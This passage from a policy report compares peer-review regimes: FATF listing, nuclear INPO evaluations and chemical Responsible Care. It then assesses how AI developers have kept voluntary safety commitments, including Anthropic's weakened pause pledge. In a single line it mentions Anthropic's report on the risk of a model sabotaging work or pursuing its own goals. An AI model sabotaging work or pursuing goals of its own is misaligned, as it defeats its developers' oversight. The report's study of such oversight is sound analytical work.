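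The new rules apply only to the current round of evaluations. Angola, one of the least developed countries, joined the grey list within days of the announcement. The reform also means that the Task Force gives up some of its influence over the countries it spares. Some critics think listing ruins poor economies and others think it has no financial effect, but they cannot both be right about the average country. If Case-Ruchala and Nance are right, poor countries suffer less from the list than governments fear, but they still have to spend scarce staff time getting off it.

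### Leniency towards powerful members

The Task Force has grey-listed some of its own members, including Iceland, Turkey and South Africa. The 22 jurisdictions in the Institute for Financial Integrity's guide include Kuwait, Monaco and Bulgaria, but no G7 country.

In response to the reform, Tom Keatinge, a financial crime expert at the London think tank RUSI, called for the Task Force to hold "the international financial centers that continue to facilitate global illicit flows" to higher standards (RUSI, *FATF Unveils New ‘Gray List’ Criteria, Easing Pressure on Poorer Countries*, 2024). Large centres can afford good lawyers and well-staffed agencies, so they tend to do well on paper even though far more criminal money passes through them.

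Singapore's report gives this complaint some support. The assessors found that financial supervisors rarely punished institutions, and that the penalties were out of proportion to the risks. Singapore also had incomplete statistics on the scope and findings of almost all of its central bank's supervisory work. Because the burden of proof is on the country, these gaps might have led to a moderate rating, but the assessors accepted case studies instead and rated financial supervision substantial. They may have had good reasons, and a lower rating on this outcome alone would still have left Singapore one such rating short of enhanced follow-up. But a poorer country with equally incomplete records might not have received the same benefit of the doubt.

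Politics influences the lists more than the ratings, because every public statement needs a consensus. The Task Force suspended Russia's membership in February 2023, a year after Russia invaded Ukraine. Ukraine has repeatedly asked the Task Force to blacklist Russia, but Russia was not on the blacklist in January 2026. A few governments can block a listing to protect a partner, however strong the technical case is.

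### Whether money laundering has fallen

Nobody knows whether the Task Force has reduced money laundering, because launderers hide what they do and there is no reliable record of how much they move each year. The Task Force's effectiveness ratings measure only whether authorities achieve results such as convictions and confiscations, which is closer to what the first section calls compliance than to a fall in the crime itself.

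The difference is easy to see in Singapore, which confiscated about $2.9 billion between 2020 and 2024. The authorities may have become better at catching launderers, or more criminal money may have arrived. In one case, made public in 2023, foreigners had brought in billions from illegal online gambling. The assessors cited it as proof both of good police work and of Singapore's appeal to criminals.

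## Companies reviewing companies: nuclear power and chemicals

AI developers compete for customers, so industries in which companies review one another are a closer comparison than committees of governments. The American nuclear power and chemical industries each tried to police their own members after an accident turned the public against the whole industry. Nuclear power companies let staff from other companies inspect their plants, while chemical companies graded themselves for more than a decade.

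### An institute without legal powers

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission concluded that meeting the government's rules was not enough and told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence." Utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) the same year. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that every American utility with a nuclear plant now belongs to it.

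The operators joined the institute mainly to protect themselves. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, describes them as "hostages of each other," a phrase from the title of Joseph Rees's history of the institute. One careless operator could bring protests and expensive new rules on all the others. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging details about both companies began to come out, and other plant owners pressed them to settle.

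INPO's main tool is the plant evaluation. It evaluated each plant about every 17 months, according to GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by Congress's audit office. The teams combine the institute's own experienced staff with people whom utilities lend from other plants, according to slides published by CSIS, a Washington think tank. They compare the plant with objectives more demanding than the government's regulations. The industry helps write these objectives, but the institute has the final say.

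The evaluators tell a plant where it falls short but let it decide how to improve. Between visits, the institute collects data on equipment, power output and incidents, and managers can compare their plant with the rest of the industry, an INPO executive explained in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*. Ho Nieh, chair of the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), told Camacho that the institute's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does."

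INPO also gives each plant a confidential rating. Rees describes an annual closed meeting where INPO's president showed chief executives the latest results for every utility, by name. The executives who felt embarrassed also controlled their utilities' budgets, unlike most delegates to the bribery reviews.

Some members resisted INPO during its first five years, and the industry responded by giving it more authority. If a plant doesn't improve, INPO can take the matter to the company's board. Its pressure has led companies to replace executives and can lead them to shut down a plant.

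Poor performance also costs utilities money. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by the utilities, covers damage to plants and the cost of replacement power. A utility has to be an INPO member to buy a policy, and INPO's evaluations affect the premium. The law doesn't require utilities to join INPO, but leaving would be expensive because they could no longer buy this insurance.

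If all this fails, INPO can go to the NRC, which can fine a utility or revoke its licence. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that INPO had twice shown the NRC its own assessment of a member. The NRC then made its own inspection, and in one case it ordered a shutdown. Trout reports that, in what may be one of these cases, INPO had a utility's chief executive and chief operating officer removed by passing damaging information to the NRC.

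The institute was never meant to replace the regulator. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a co-chairman of the presidential inquiry said the inquiry might recommend a similar body for offshore drilling, but only in addition to strong federal regulation (Claims Journal, 2010).

### What happened at the plants

The United States has not had another accident like Three Mile Island, but accidents on that scale were rare before 1979 too, so this is only weak evidence that peer review works.

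Unplanned shutdowns are more informative because they are more common, and each one means something has gone wrong. According to Camacho, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology modelled the institute's effects in 1998 and found that its work had led to fewer unplanned shutdowns and more time at full power. American reactors produced less than 60% of their maximum output in 1980 and have produced about 90% since the early 2000s.

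The reviews probably contributed to this improvement, but nobody can reliably say how much. Every utility joined, so there are no non-members to compare them with. The NRC also tightened its own rules after the accident, and operators gained years of experience and had a commercial reason to improve. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million. Trout calls the institute an unusually effective case of self-regulation, which is a fair reading of the case histories.

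Reviews of management can also miss faults in equipment. In the mid-1980s, equipment failures and operator errors disabled the system that supplied water to the reactor at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. A special NRC team had examined the plant's management controls in 1984 without detecting the danger. INPO's evaluations at the time were similar to that team's inspections, though more comprehensive. The NRC later switched to inspections that followed a single safety system from its design to its testing. Reviewers of an AI company could make the same mistake if they read its procedures and interviewed its managers but never tested its models.

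Successful peer review can also tempt the regulator to do less. In 1982 the NRC cut its special team inspections from ten a year to between three and six, because INPO was making similar visits. Nieh now cites the industry's strong safety culture to justify a plan for fewer inspections at power plants. But INPO's influence depends partly on the regulator behind it, so such cuts could weaken that culture.

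### Findings the public cannot read

INPO sends its evaluation reports to its member utilities and to NEIL. The NRC's resident inspectors have to read them at the plant, but may not keep copies or use them as a basis for regulatory action. In 1991 even the companies that insured plants against claims from the public did not receive them.

INPO told GAO that publishing its evaluation reports would make its members defensive. Plant staff would be less open with the evaluators, and a utility worried about its finances and reputation would concentrate on meeting legal requirements instead of exceeding them. The reports also mostly list shortcomings against a standard of excellence, so an outsider might mistake a well-run plant for a dangerous one.

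In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, a campaign group, asked the NRC for another set of INPO documents, the reports that warn utilities about significant events at other plants. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled seven to four that the government may withhold commercial information that a company supplies voluntarily and would not normally publish.

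The judges never established whether secrecy makes people more candid. A year earlier, a panel of the same court had asked for testimony from ordinary plant employees on this, but the full court set the panel's decision aside and adopted a general rule instead. The argument that secrecy helps is plausible, since an engineer is more likely to admit a mistake to a colleague than to a newspaper, but it came mainly from INPO, which wanted to keep its reports private.

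GAO found that about 12 times in two years, the NRC decided not to issue a public safety notice because INPO had already warned the utilities in private. In February 1990, for example, NRC staff were drafting a notice about badly adjusted relief valves at three plants, a fault that could disable a safety system. INPO sent its own warning first, and the NRC dropped the notice. Operators' reports on individual events were public, but people living near other plants would have had to work out for themselves that the fault might be widespread. GAO recommended that the NRC issue its notices regardless of what INPO had sent.

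The institute keeps its findings from the public, but other chief executives, the insurer and the regulator's inspectors can see when a plant is performing badly and can act on it. Confidential findings can therefore make a company keep a promise without giving outsiders much reason to believe that it will. A resident near a nuclear plant has to trust the NRC, which has seen the evidence. If AI developers wanted to convince the public through a confidential review, they would need someone with similar standing to read the findings and state publicly whether each company had kept its commitments.

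Operators around the world founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators in 1989, three years after the Chernobyl disaster. It also sends staff from other plants to carry out reviews and keeps the results confidential. These reviews are separate from the safety reviews that governments hold under an international convention. But its members answer to different national regulators, some much weaker than the NRC, and have no common insurer. Tokyo Electric Power was a member when reactors at its Fukushima plant melted down in 2011.

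### Chemical companies grade themselves

In December 1984 gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. Industry polls showed that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one company from another. Jennifer Nash, who has studied trade associations' environmental codes, observes that they have appeared only in industries that the public considers unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control.

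The Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted its Responsible Care programme in 1989 and required every member to take part. It had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them. The codes specified what a company should do, but not what results it should achieve. Companies had to keep reducing their waste, for example, but each decided by how much. According to King and Lenox, a company could have met this requirement by using less paper in its offices.

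Each year companies assessed their own progress and sent the results, signed by the chief executive, to the association. No outsider had to check them. The association's policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the codes, but when King and Lenox published their study in 2000, it had never expelled one. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist." Part of the reason was antitrust law, which often limits how far competitors can punish one another.

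The programme might still have worked. The association held thousands of meetings a year where companies could exchange advice, and an executive whose company was falling behind might feel ashamed in front of the others. But membership could also provide what King and Lenox called a "smoke screen." A careless company could join, look much like a careful one and face less pressure to improve.

### What King and Lenox found

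King and Lenox tested these possibilities with a federal database in which factories report their releases of toxic chemicals. They followed 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Of these companies, 130 belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. Members were larger than average and owned about a third of the plants.

Simply adding up the pounds released would have been misleading, because some chemicals do far more harm than others. King and Lenox weighted each one by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol, a common solvent. For each year, they then estimated how much a plant of a given size and line of business would normally emit, and compared it with what the plant reported:

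relative emissions = actual emissions − predicted emissions

A plant with a positive score was dirtier than similar plants. It improved if its score fell from one year to the next.

Companies that were dirtier than others in their line of business were more likely to join the programme. In the main comparison, members then improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, the effect of membership was no longer statistically significant, but that test relied on the few companies that joined or left during the period. They were therefore fairly confident that membership had not sped up improvement, but more cautious about whether it had slowed it.

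The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half in these years. Responsible Care members improved no faster after 1990 than before, while the rest of the industry began improving faster. The association could easily have presented its members' share of the fall as proof that the programme worked, but the comparison with non-members does not support that claim. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to the companies outside it. If so, it did some good that a comparison of members and non-members would miss.

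Another possible explanation is that members reported their emissions more carefully and so looked dirtier at the start than they really were. The statistical models also explained only a small part of the differences in improvement between companies. And the study measured routine emissions, although an accident had done the most damage to the industry's reputation.

Economists later studied data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and reached a harsher conclusion. Dirtier companies may have more reason to join, so the economists tried to separate the effect of membership from the reasons for joining. For example, they used the fact that some companies had belonged to the association before Responsible Care existed. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%, while the average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year.

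The same economists found in separate work that members had considerably fewer accidents. The two results are compatible, because a serious accident makes the news the next day and can hurt every chemical company, whereas few people notice when a plant's emissions are slightly too high.

### Outside certification

After 2002 the association required its members to obtain certification from outside auditors. Andrew King writes in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that a federal report credited his and Lenox's research with a direct role in improving the programme. The trade magazine Chemical Processing called the programme's evolution "remarkable" and contrasted its compulsory audits with voluntary measures in other industries.

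Companies can no longer join and do nothing, as some could before. But auditors mainly certify that a company has a proper management system, and a company with a good system can still set itself an easy target. The studies of the 1990s cannot show whether the audited programme reduces pollution, and there is much less evidence about it than about the earlier version.

### Why the nuclear reviews had more force

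| | INPO | Responsible Care before certification |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses a member | INPO staff and people from other plants | The member itself |
| Who sees the results | Other chief executives, the insurer and the regulator's inspectors | The trade association |
| What a poor performer risks | Higher premiums, pressure on its board, a report to the regulator | Offers of help and gentle pressure |
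| Size | 27 members in 2007, according to the NRC | 130 to 160 companies in King and Lenox's sample |
| Companies outside | No utility with a nuclear plant | About nine in ten chemical companies |

A shared reputation cannot explain the whole difference, because chemical companies had one too. King and Lenox point out that pollution hurt these companies only if it damaged the industry's image. The chemical industry's association could therefore protect its members by improving that image instead of reducing the pollution. Nuclear operators could also try to improve their image, but advertising would not have helped them much after a second meltdown.

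Rivalry was also weaker in nuclear power. When INPO began, most American utilities had a local monopoly and regulated prices, so a visiting engineer's employer was not competing for the plant's customers. Some states have since opened their electricity markets to competition, and INPO has survived. But an engineer who learns how another plant maintains its pumps can do little with the knowledge except run a plant better, while an engineer from a rival AI company might learn how to build a stronger model.

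Both industries kept their assessments private. At nuclear plants, secrecy may have encouraged staff to speak openly to evaluators who could check what they said. In the chemical industry, nobody was checking, so secrecy mostly protected companies that had done little.

King and Lenox attribute much of INPO's success to the NRC, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet." Chemical companies had government regulators too, but their trade association had no independent assessment of a bad member to give those regulators. Inspection probably has to come before punishment, because even a very large penalty has little effect if a breach is almost certain to go unnoticed.

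King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders," people who know enough to judge a company but don't belong to the industry. They present this as a hypothesis because they studied only one industry and relied on Rees for the other.

### From reactors to AI developers

Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, are more hopeful about what AI companies could do together. They draw four lessons from aviation and four from nuclear power, using regulators' documents, expert assessments, incident statistics and case histories. They conclude that voluntary initiatives can serve an important function by applying companies' expertise and resources to new risks. They make five recommendations to industry consortia and two to national regulators, so they don't expect companies to manage alone.

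Simpson and colleagues qualify the lessons for AI, but they chose two industries in which consortia had helped to improve safety. The chemical industry's record is needed to correct for that choice, because it shows that an industry body can have codes, meetings and signatures from chief executives without making its members improve any faster than other companies.

In a brief on sharing information and responding to incidents, the Frontier Model Forum (2026), an association of leading AI developers, cites aviation and nuclear energy as sources of useful frameworks. Its members signed an agreement in March 2025 to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, according to its *FMF Information Sharing*. This exchange resembles the warnings that INPO sends to utilities after an incident rather than INPO's inspections, which would show whether a company had kept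 a promise.

Trout thinks the Forum may be the beginning of an AI counterpart to INPO but has "a very long way to go." Competitors would have to trust one another, avoid breaking antitrust law and overcome very different views of the risks. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, the Forum has no statutory authority, compulsory membership or government oversight.

AI developers may not yet feel like hostages of one another either. Nuclear operators had a financial reason to police one another before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Under a law that Congress amended in 1975, each had to help pay for a major accident at any other operator's plant. But they would pay only after an accident, and they created no effective body to prevent one until Three Mile Island. AI companies would need more foresight, since the purpose of reviewing one another would be to prevent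 the first disaster.

Young technology firms may be hard to persuade to join, as the newest nuclear companies show. Some come from Silicon Valley and have a different safety culture from the established utilities. Of nine companies in a federal programme for new reactors, only one, Natura Resources, had joined INPO's programme for suppliers by April 2026. An adviser to another, Aalo Atomics, told Camacho that it was too early to commit without knowing how the NRC would oversee small reactors. Oklo, which has the support of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, hoped to join as early as this year. Many of these companies are years away from generating electricity, and they may join when they need insurance.

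Trout proposes using insurance to bring AI developers together, rather than waiting for an accident to do it. Governments would require the largest developers to insure against catastrophic risks, preferably through a mutual insurer like NEIL. The insurer could inspect its members and charge careless ones more, giving reviewers a penalty that Responsible Care lacked. But Trout works for a company that insures AI, and an insurer would struggle to set fair premiums for disasters that have never happened.

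## The AI safety promises made since 2023 and how they have been kept

AI developers began making joint safety promises before their industry had suffered an accident like Three Mile Island or Bhopal. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. They promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, and protect their unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could use to run it. They also promised to reward outsiders who report flaws, help people recognise AI-generated content, publish what their models can and cannot do, study harm to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change.

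*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody set up a way to monitor these commitments or tell the public about progress. The July text also covered only models more powerful than the industry's best at the time, so a company just behind the leaders could argue that it had promised nothing. For the companies that signed in September, the White House changed this to models more powerful than each company's own best.

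In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments obtained a more demanding set of promises at a summit in Seoul. The 16 original signatories included Zhipu from China, Mistral from France, Samsung from South Korea and G42 from the United Arab Emirates. According to *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The framework had to define the thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. The signatories promised that "in the extreme" they would not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

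The Seoul commitments therefore had a deadline and a rule for stopping, but no reviewer. Each company sets its own thresholds, with advice from its home government "as appropriate," and must explain how, "if at all," outsiders help check its conduct. It can also withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or reveal too many commercial secrets.

### Which promises an outsider could check

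The promises differ greatly in what it would take to verify them.

| Promise | What an outsider needs |
|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework by a set date | The company's website and a calendar |
| Report a model's abilities and limits, and reward people who find flaws | Published documents and a way to test whether they are accurate |
| Test models before release and guard their weights | Internal records, interviews with staff and access to systems |
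| Judge whether a model has crossed a risk threshold | The test results and enough expertise to dispute the company's reading of them |
| Do not develop or deploy a model if the risk is too high | All of the above, before the company makes its decision |

The promise in the last row matters most and is the hardest to check. It has no visible effect until a model reaches the threshold, and the company decides when that happens. On 10 February 2026, for example, Anthropic announced that its Claude Opus 4.6 model could not yet fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. If the model had crossed that threshold, the company would have had to set out the risks of a model pursuing its own goals and explain how it had reduced them. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage although it was not obliged to. It admitted that ruling the threshold out was becoming harder and relied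 on more subjective judgements than it would like. Readers of the announcement could not tell whether a stricter judge would have decided that the model had crossed the threshold. Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the threshold with a higher one.

### Scoring companies from their own documents

Wang and colleagues at Brown, Harvard and Stanford made the most thorough attempt to check whether companies had kept the White House commitments. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the original wording. For example, the commitment on research into societal risks became four questions: whether a company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy, and protects children.

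A company received a point if its own public documents, published by the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the question asked. The team ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question, and the whole team discussed the cases where they differed. The two scorers agreed 75.6% of the time, which is not very high for questions with only two possible answers. The team attributes much of the disagreement to the vagueness of the commitments.

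The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off date, came last with 13%. The six companies that then belonged to the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places. They may have taken the commitments more seriously, but they also had more staff to write about their work, and Forum membership helped them earn a point for sharing information about risks.

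The companies did much worse on securing model weights, averaging 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9%, but only the 17% figure fits the scores it reports for individual companies.) OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, with two points out of three each. Only Anthropic had publicly said it had a programme to detect threats from its own staff.

A company can score zero because its security is weak or because it doesn't describe its security publicly. Withholding details is easier to defend for security than in other areas, because a detailed description could help a thief. Some companies also develop few models of their own, so they have little to protect. Wang and colleagues reply that at least one company had met each of the three security criteria through public documents, so the others could probably disclose more without helping attackers.

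Other points were too easy to earn. Companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-generated audio and images, partly because those without models that generate audio or images got full marks automatically. The eight companies with such models averaged 84%. All 16 companies had reported what their models could do, which they would have wanted to advertise anyway. Meta's work with two child-protection organisations earned it the point for protecting children, although the encryption on its platforms makes sexual exploitation harder to detect.

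The scores therefore measure what companies disclose. A company with excellent security would score zero if it kept its practices secret, and a well-written web page could earn a company two out of three even if its security were poor. The scores also don't show whether a company changed anything because of its promise, since it may have had the same practices before July 2023. In the terms of the first section, the study offers some evidence of implementation but very little of compliance. It does identify companies that had not claimed to do what they had promised. Wang and colleagues want future signatories to publish a report after six months listing what they did about each commitment and which actions were new.

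Wang and colleagues also describe other attempts to track how companies are doing. After one year, MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signatories what they had done, and six replied. The magazine found progress on testing and on labelling AI-generated content, but less on sharing information and public reporting. The Foundation Model Transparency Index grades developers every year on 100 questions about their data, models and products. All these efforts are limited because outsiders cannot observe what happens inside the companies.

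### The Seoul deadline

The Paris summit opened on 10 February 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had safety frameworks, and Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in early February, just in time for the summit. The British and South Korean governments' list of signatories had also grown by then, according to the official page for the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

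Elon Musk's company xAI published only a draft and said that a revised version would follow within three months, but it missed that deadline. The Midas Project, a watchdog group tracking the Seoul promises, drew attention to this in May, and xAI published the finished framework in August. As with Denmark's late reports to the bribery group, the criticism may have helped, but xAI might have finished the document anyway.

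Other signatories published no framework. In March 2026 GovAI counted 12 companies with frameworks of this kind, including Anthropic. Even if all 12 were among the original 16 signatories, at least four signatories still had no framework a year after the deadline. This was the easiest promise to check, and the companies that broke it seem to have faced few consequences.

Public comment has also changed the text of a framework, though only slightly. After Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, readers complained that two passages were unclear. One defined a threshold as the point at which AI could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year," which could have meant progress in AI's overall abilities or in researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic specified overall abilities. It also clarified that it could still pause development whenever it thought this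 was right, even if the policy did not require it. The company said neither edit significantly changed the substance. Anthropic did not restore the obligation to pause that critics of the rewrite had wanted.

### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

Anthropic weakened its promise in stages. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the two earlier versions in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), and the latest wording comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

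| Version | What Anthropic wrote |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | If it cannot comply with its own safety procedures, "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment" |
| October 2024 | If a rival passes a threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic "might lower its Required Safeguards" |
| February 2026 | On the measures it recommends to the whole industry: "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" |

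The 2023 policy contained an exception, but only for an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The 2024 version widened this to cover any rival that was about to pass a threshold without similar safeguards. Anthropic's commitments were therefore already conditional before 2026, but GovAI explains that the company used to start from a high level of protection that it might lower if others fell short. It now starts from a lower level and will add the stronger measures only if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

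Anthropic did not remove any existing safeguards. It also promised that if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon match that model, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise lapses once the company no longer believes it has a significant lead.

Anthropic argued for the change by saying that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models," as Futurism reported. Anthropic's board approved the new policy unanimously, according to Slashdot's summary of the same interview.

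Anthropic also had a practical reason for changing the policy, because the higher levels might require security that no company can achieve alone. It cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that protection against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have technically kept its promise by defining the higher levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would undermine the policy's purpose. GovAI adds that the old rules gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since that could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

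Few critics wanted Anthropic to pause merely because it had once said it would. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, called the old policy unworkable and agreed that the company should drop it. He objected that Anthropic had benefited from a promise it was never likely to keep. Habryka, as quoted by Mowshowitz, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and that people who questioned this were often met with scorn. Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic researcher, told one sceptic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear." After Anthropic rewrote the policy, Hubinger replied that he had been describing where the lines were and had not claimed that they would never move.

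Anthropic's policy always allowed for revision. But Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, conceded in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic had committed to pausing unilaterally, and that the company was responsible for this. His concession is strong evidence that outsiders had not misread the company. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic should face consequences for changing its mind, even if the change was right, because breaking the promise makes it harder for companies and governments to trust one another in future. He also gives the company credit for announcing the change in advance instead of quietly breaking its promise later.

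GovAI's reviewers were at first negative about Anthropic's retreat from its pledge to pause, but became more favourable. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. If it had kept the pledge and then used the exception, it would have had a reason to argue that its models added little risk, even when they added a lot. The reviewers therefore preferred an open retreat with more reporting. They also warned that other companies might copy the retreat without the reporting, and that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

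Peer review could have shown well before 2026 that Anthropic's promise was weaker than many people believed. The bribery group's examiners ask governments how they would apply an exception and publish their assessment of the answers. If similar examiners had visited Anthropic in late 2024, they could have asked what the company would do if a rival passed a threshold first. An honest answer would not have made Anthropic pause, but governments and prospective employees would have relied on the promise less.

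### Smaller changes to the rules

Anthropic had also relaxed some of its rules before 2026. In October 2024 it reported several small breaches of its own policy. For example, it had finished one set of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged that the breaches posed minimal risk. It then extended the testing interval to six months, saying that rushing would make the tests worse.

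In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard it was about to apply to its most capable models. Previously, the only insiders the standard did not have to protect against were highly sophisticated ones working for a foreign state. The revision excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic called the change minor, but it might not seem minor to readers concerned about spies on the company's staff.

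Each of these changes may have been sensible, but together they make compliance harder to review, because a company that adjusts its rules to fit its conduct will always appear to follow them. Reviewers would have to compare a company's conduct with the rules that applied when it made the promise. They could do this with Anthropic, which keeps every old version of its policy on its website, though it marks the changes in only some of them.

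The Seoul commitments show why somebody needs to make that comparison. Their rule against deploying a model that is too dangerous has no exception for what competitors do, so it is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's 2026 policy. But the commitments also allow a company's approach to evolve if it publishes its reasons, as Anthropic did. It is debatable whether this allows a company to give up the rule itself, and no body has the job of deciding.

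### Similar conditions at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind, like Anthropic, has linked its safeguards to those of competitors. It wrote in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It reasoned that such measures do society little good unless the whole field applies them.

OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025 that allows it to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. In the same revision, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under its framework and left it to other policies.

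These clauses are more cautious than Anthropic's 2026 text because they keep the safeguards as the normal rule. But they also mean that none of the three companies has an unconditional policy of holding back while others proceed. The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both gave a reason around the time of Anthropic's rewrite, according to Semafor. They suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

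A promise of this kind depends on how well the company knows its rivals' safety practices. OpenAI has to judge whether another company's safeguards are comparable to its own, and Anthropic has to judge whether its competitors can make a strong case for safety. If they rely on published frameworks, they can judge only what their rivals choose to disclose, as Wang and colleagues found when scoring companies. A careful company that wrongly believes a rival has cut corners on safety could then cut corners too.

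### The Hiroshima reports

The OECD already collects information from AI companies in a common format. In 2023, as part of the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7 governments agreed on a code of conduct with 11 recommended actions for developers of advanced AI. They later asked the OECD to find ways to monitor whether companies applied the code. The OECD ran a trial in 2024 and launched a reporting framework in February 2025.

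The first version had 39 questions on topics such as risk assessment, security, incidents and the labelling of AI-generated content. The OECD received 25 reports in 2025. OECD (2025) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the organisations that answered, along with Japanese firms such as NTT and Fujitsu.

The reporting framework resembles the first stage of an OECD peer review, but most of the later stages are missing.

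| Stage | OECD review of a government | Hiroshima reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | Answers to a questionnaire, with supporting documents | Answers to a questionnaire |
| Examiners | Officials from other member governments, with the secretariat | None |
| Visit | Several days of interviews | None |
| Discussion | A meeting of all members, with the reviewed government present | None |
| Publication | Findings about one member | The organisation's own answers, in full |
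| Recommendations | Addressed to the reviewed government | None for individual organisations |
| Follow-up | A check on what the government has done | A new questionnaire each year |

The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* commits the secretariat to checking that an organisation comes from an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that its links work. Organisations attest to the accuracy of their own answers, which the secretariat does not assess.

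Companies can lose their place on the OECD's public list if it emerges that they contradicted their report in practice or gave inaccurate information. This is the closest thing to a penalty in the framework. But nobody checks the answers, so the OECD would have to learn of a false one from a journalist, an employee or a competitor.

Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) studied 24 of the first reports for *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, surveyed 110 people who work on AI and interviewed some of those involved. They found most answers too general to verify. Organisations often failed to separate what they already did from what they planned. They described their testing programmes but rarely gave figures, such as error rates, that would show how well the tests worked.

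The questions were part of the problem, because many asked only whether an organisation did something. But the companies under the most scrutiny also chose what to reveal. Some large developers relied heavily on documents they had already published and were vague about how their policies worked in practice. Smaller organisations, which had fewer such documents, often answered more directly.

Researchers at the University of Tokyo, whose work Bogen and colleagues summarise, interviewed 11 of the participating organisations and heard objections to a proposal to rank or score the reports. Governments in the bribery group resist being ranked for similar reasons. Without comparison, however, companies get little credit for strong safeguards and feel little pressure to improve weak ones.

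Defenders of the framework can answer that it exists for learning rather than enforcement. The OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI* reports that participants said the process helped them coordinate internally, compare themselves with others and clarify who was responsible for what. Lehtonen made a similar case for the OECD's environmental reviews. This benefit is plausible, but it gives outsiders no reason to believe a particular promise.

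### The second version

The OECD launched version 2.0 in May 2026. It combines tick-box answers with written explanations, which makes reports easier to compare, and it separates model developers from organisations that use the models. It also covers AI agents and is simpler for small firms to complete. The revision addressed some of the criticism from Bogen and colleagues, who had called for more structured questions and for guidance suited to each kind of organisation. They had also wanted reports to show which parts an independent auditor had checked, who did the audit and what it found. OECD (2026) mentions no such change in its summary of the new version.

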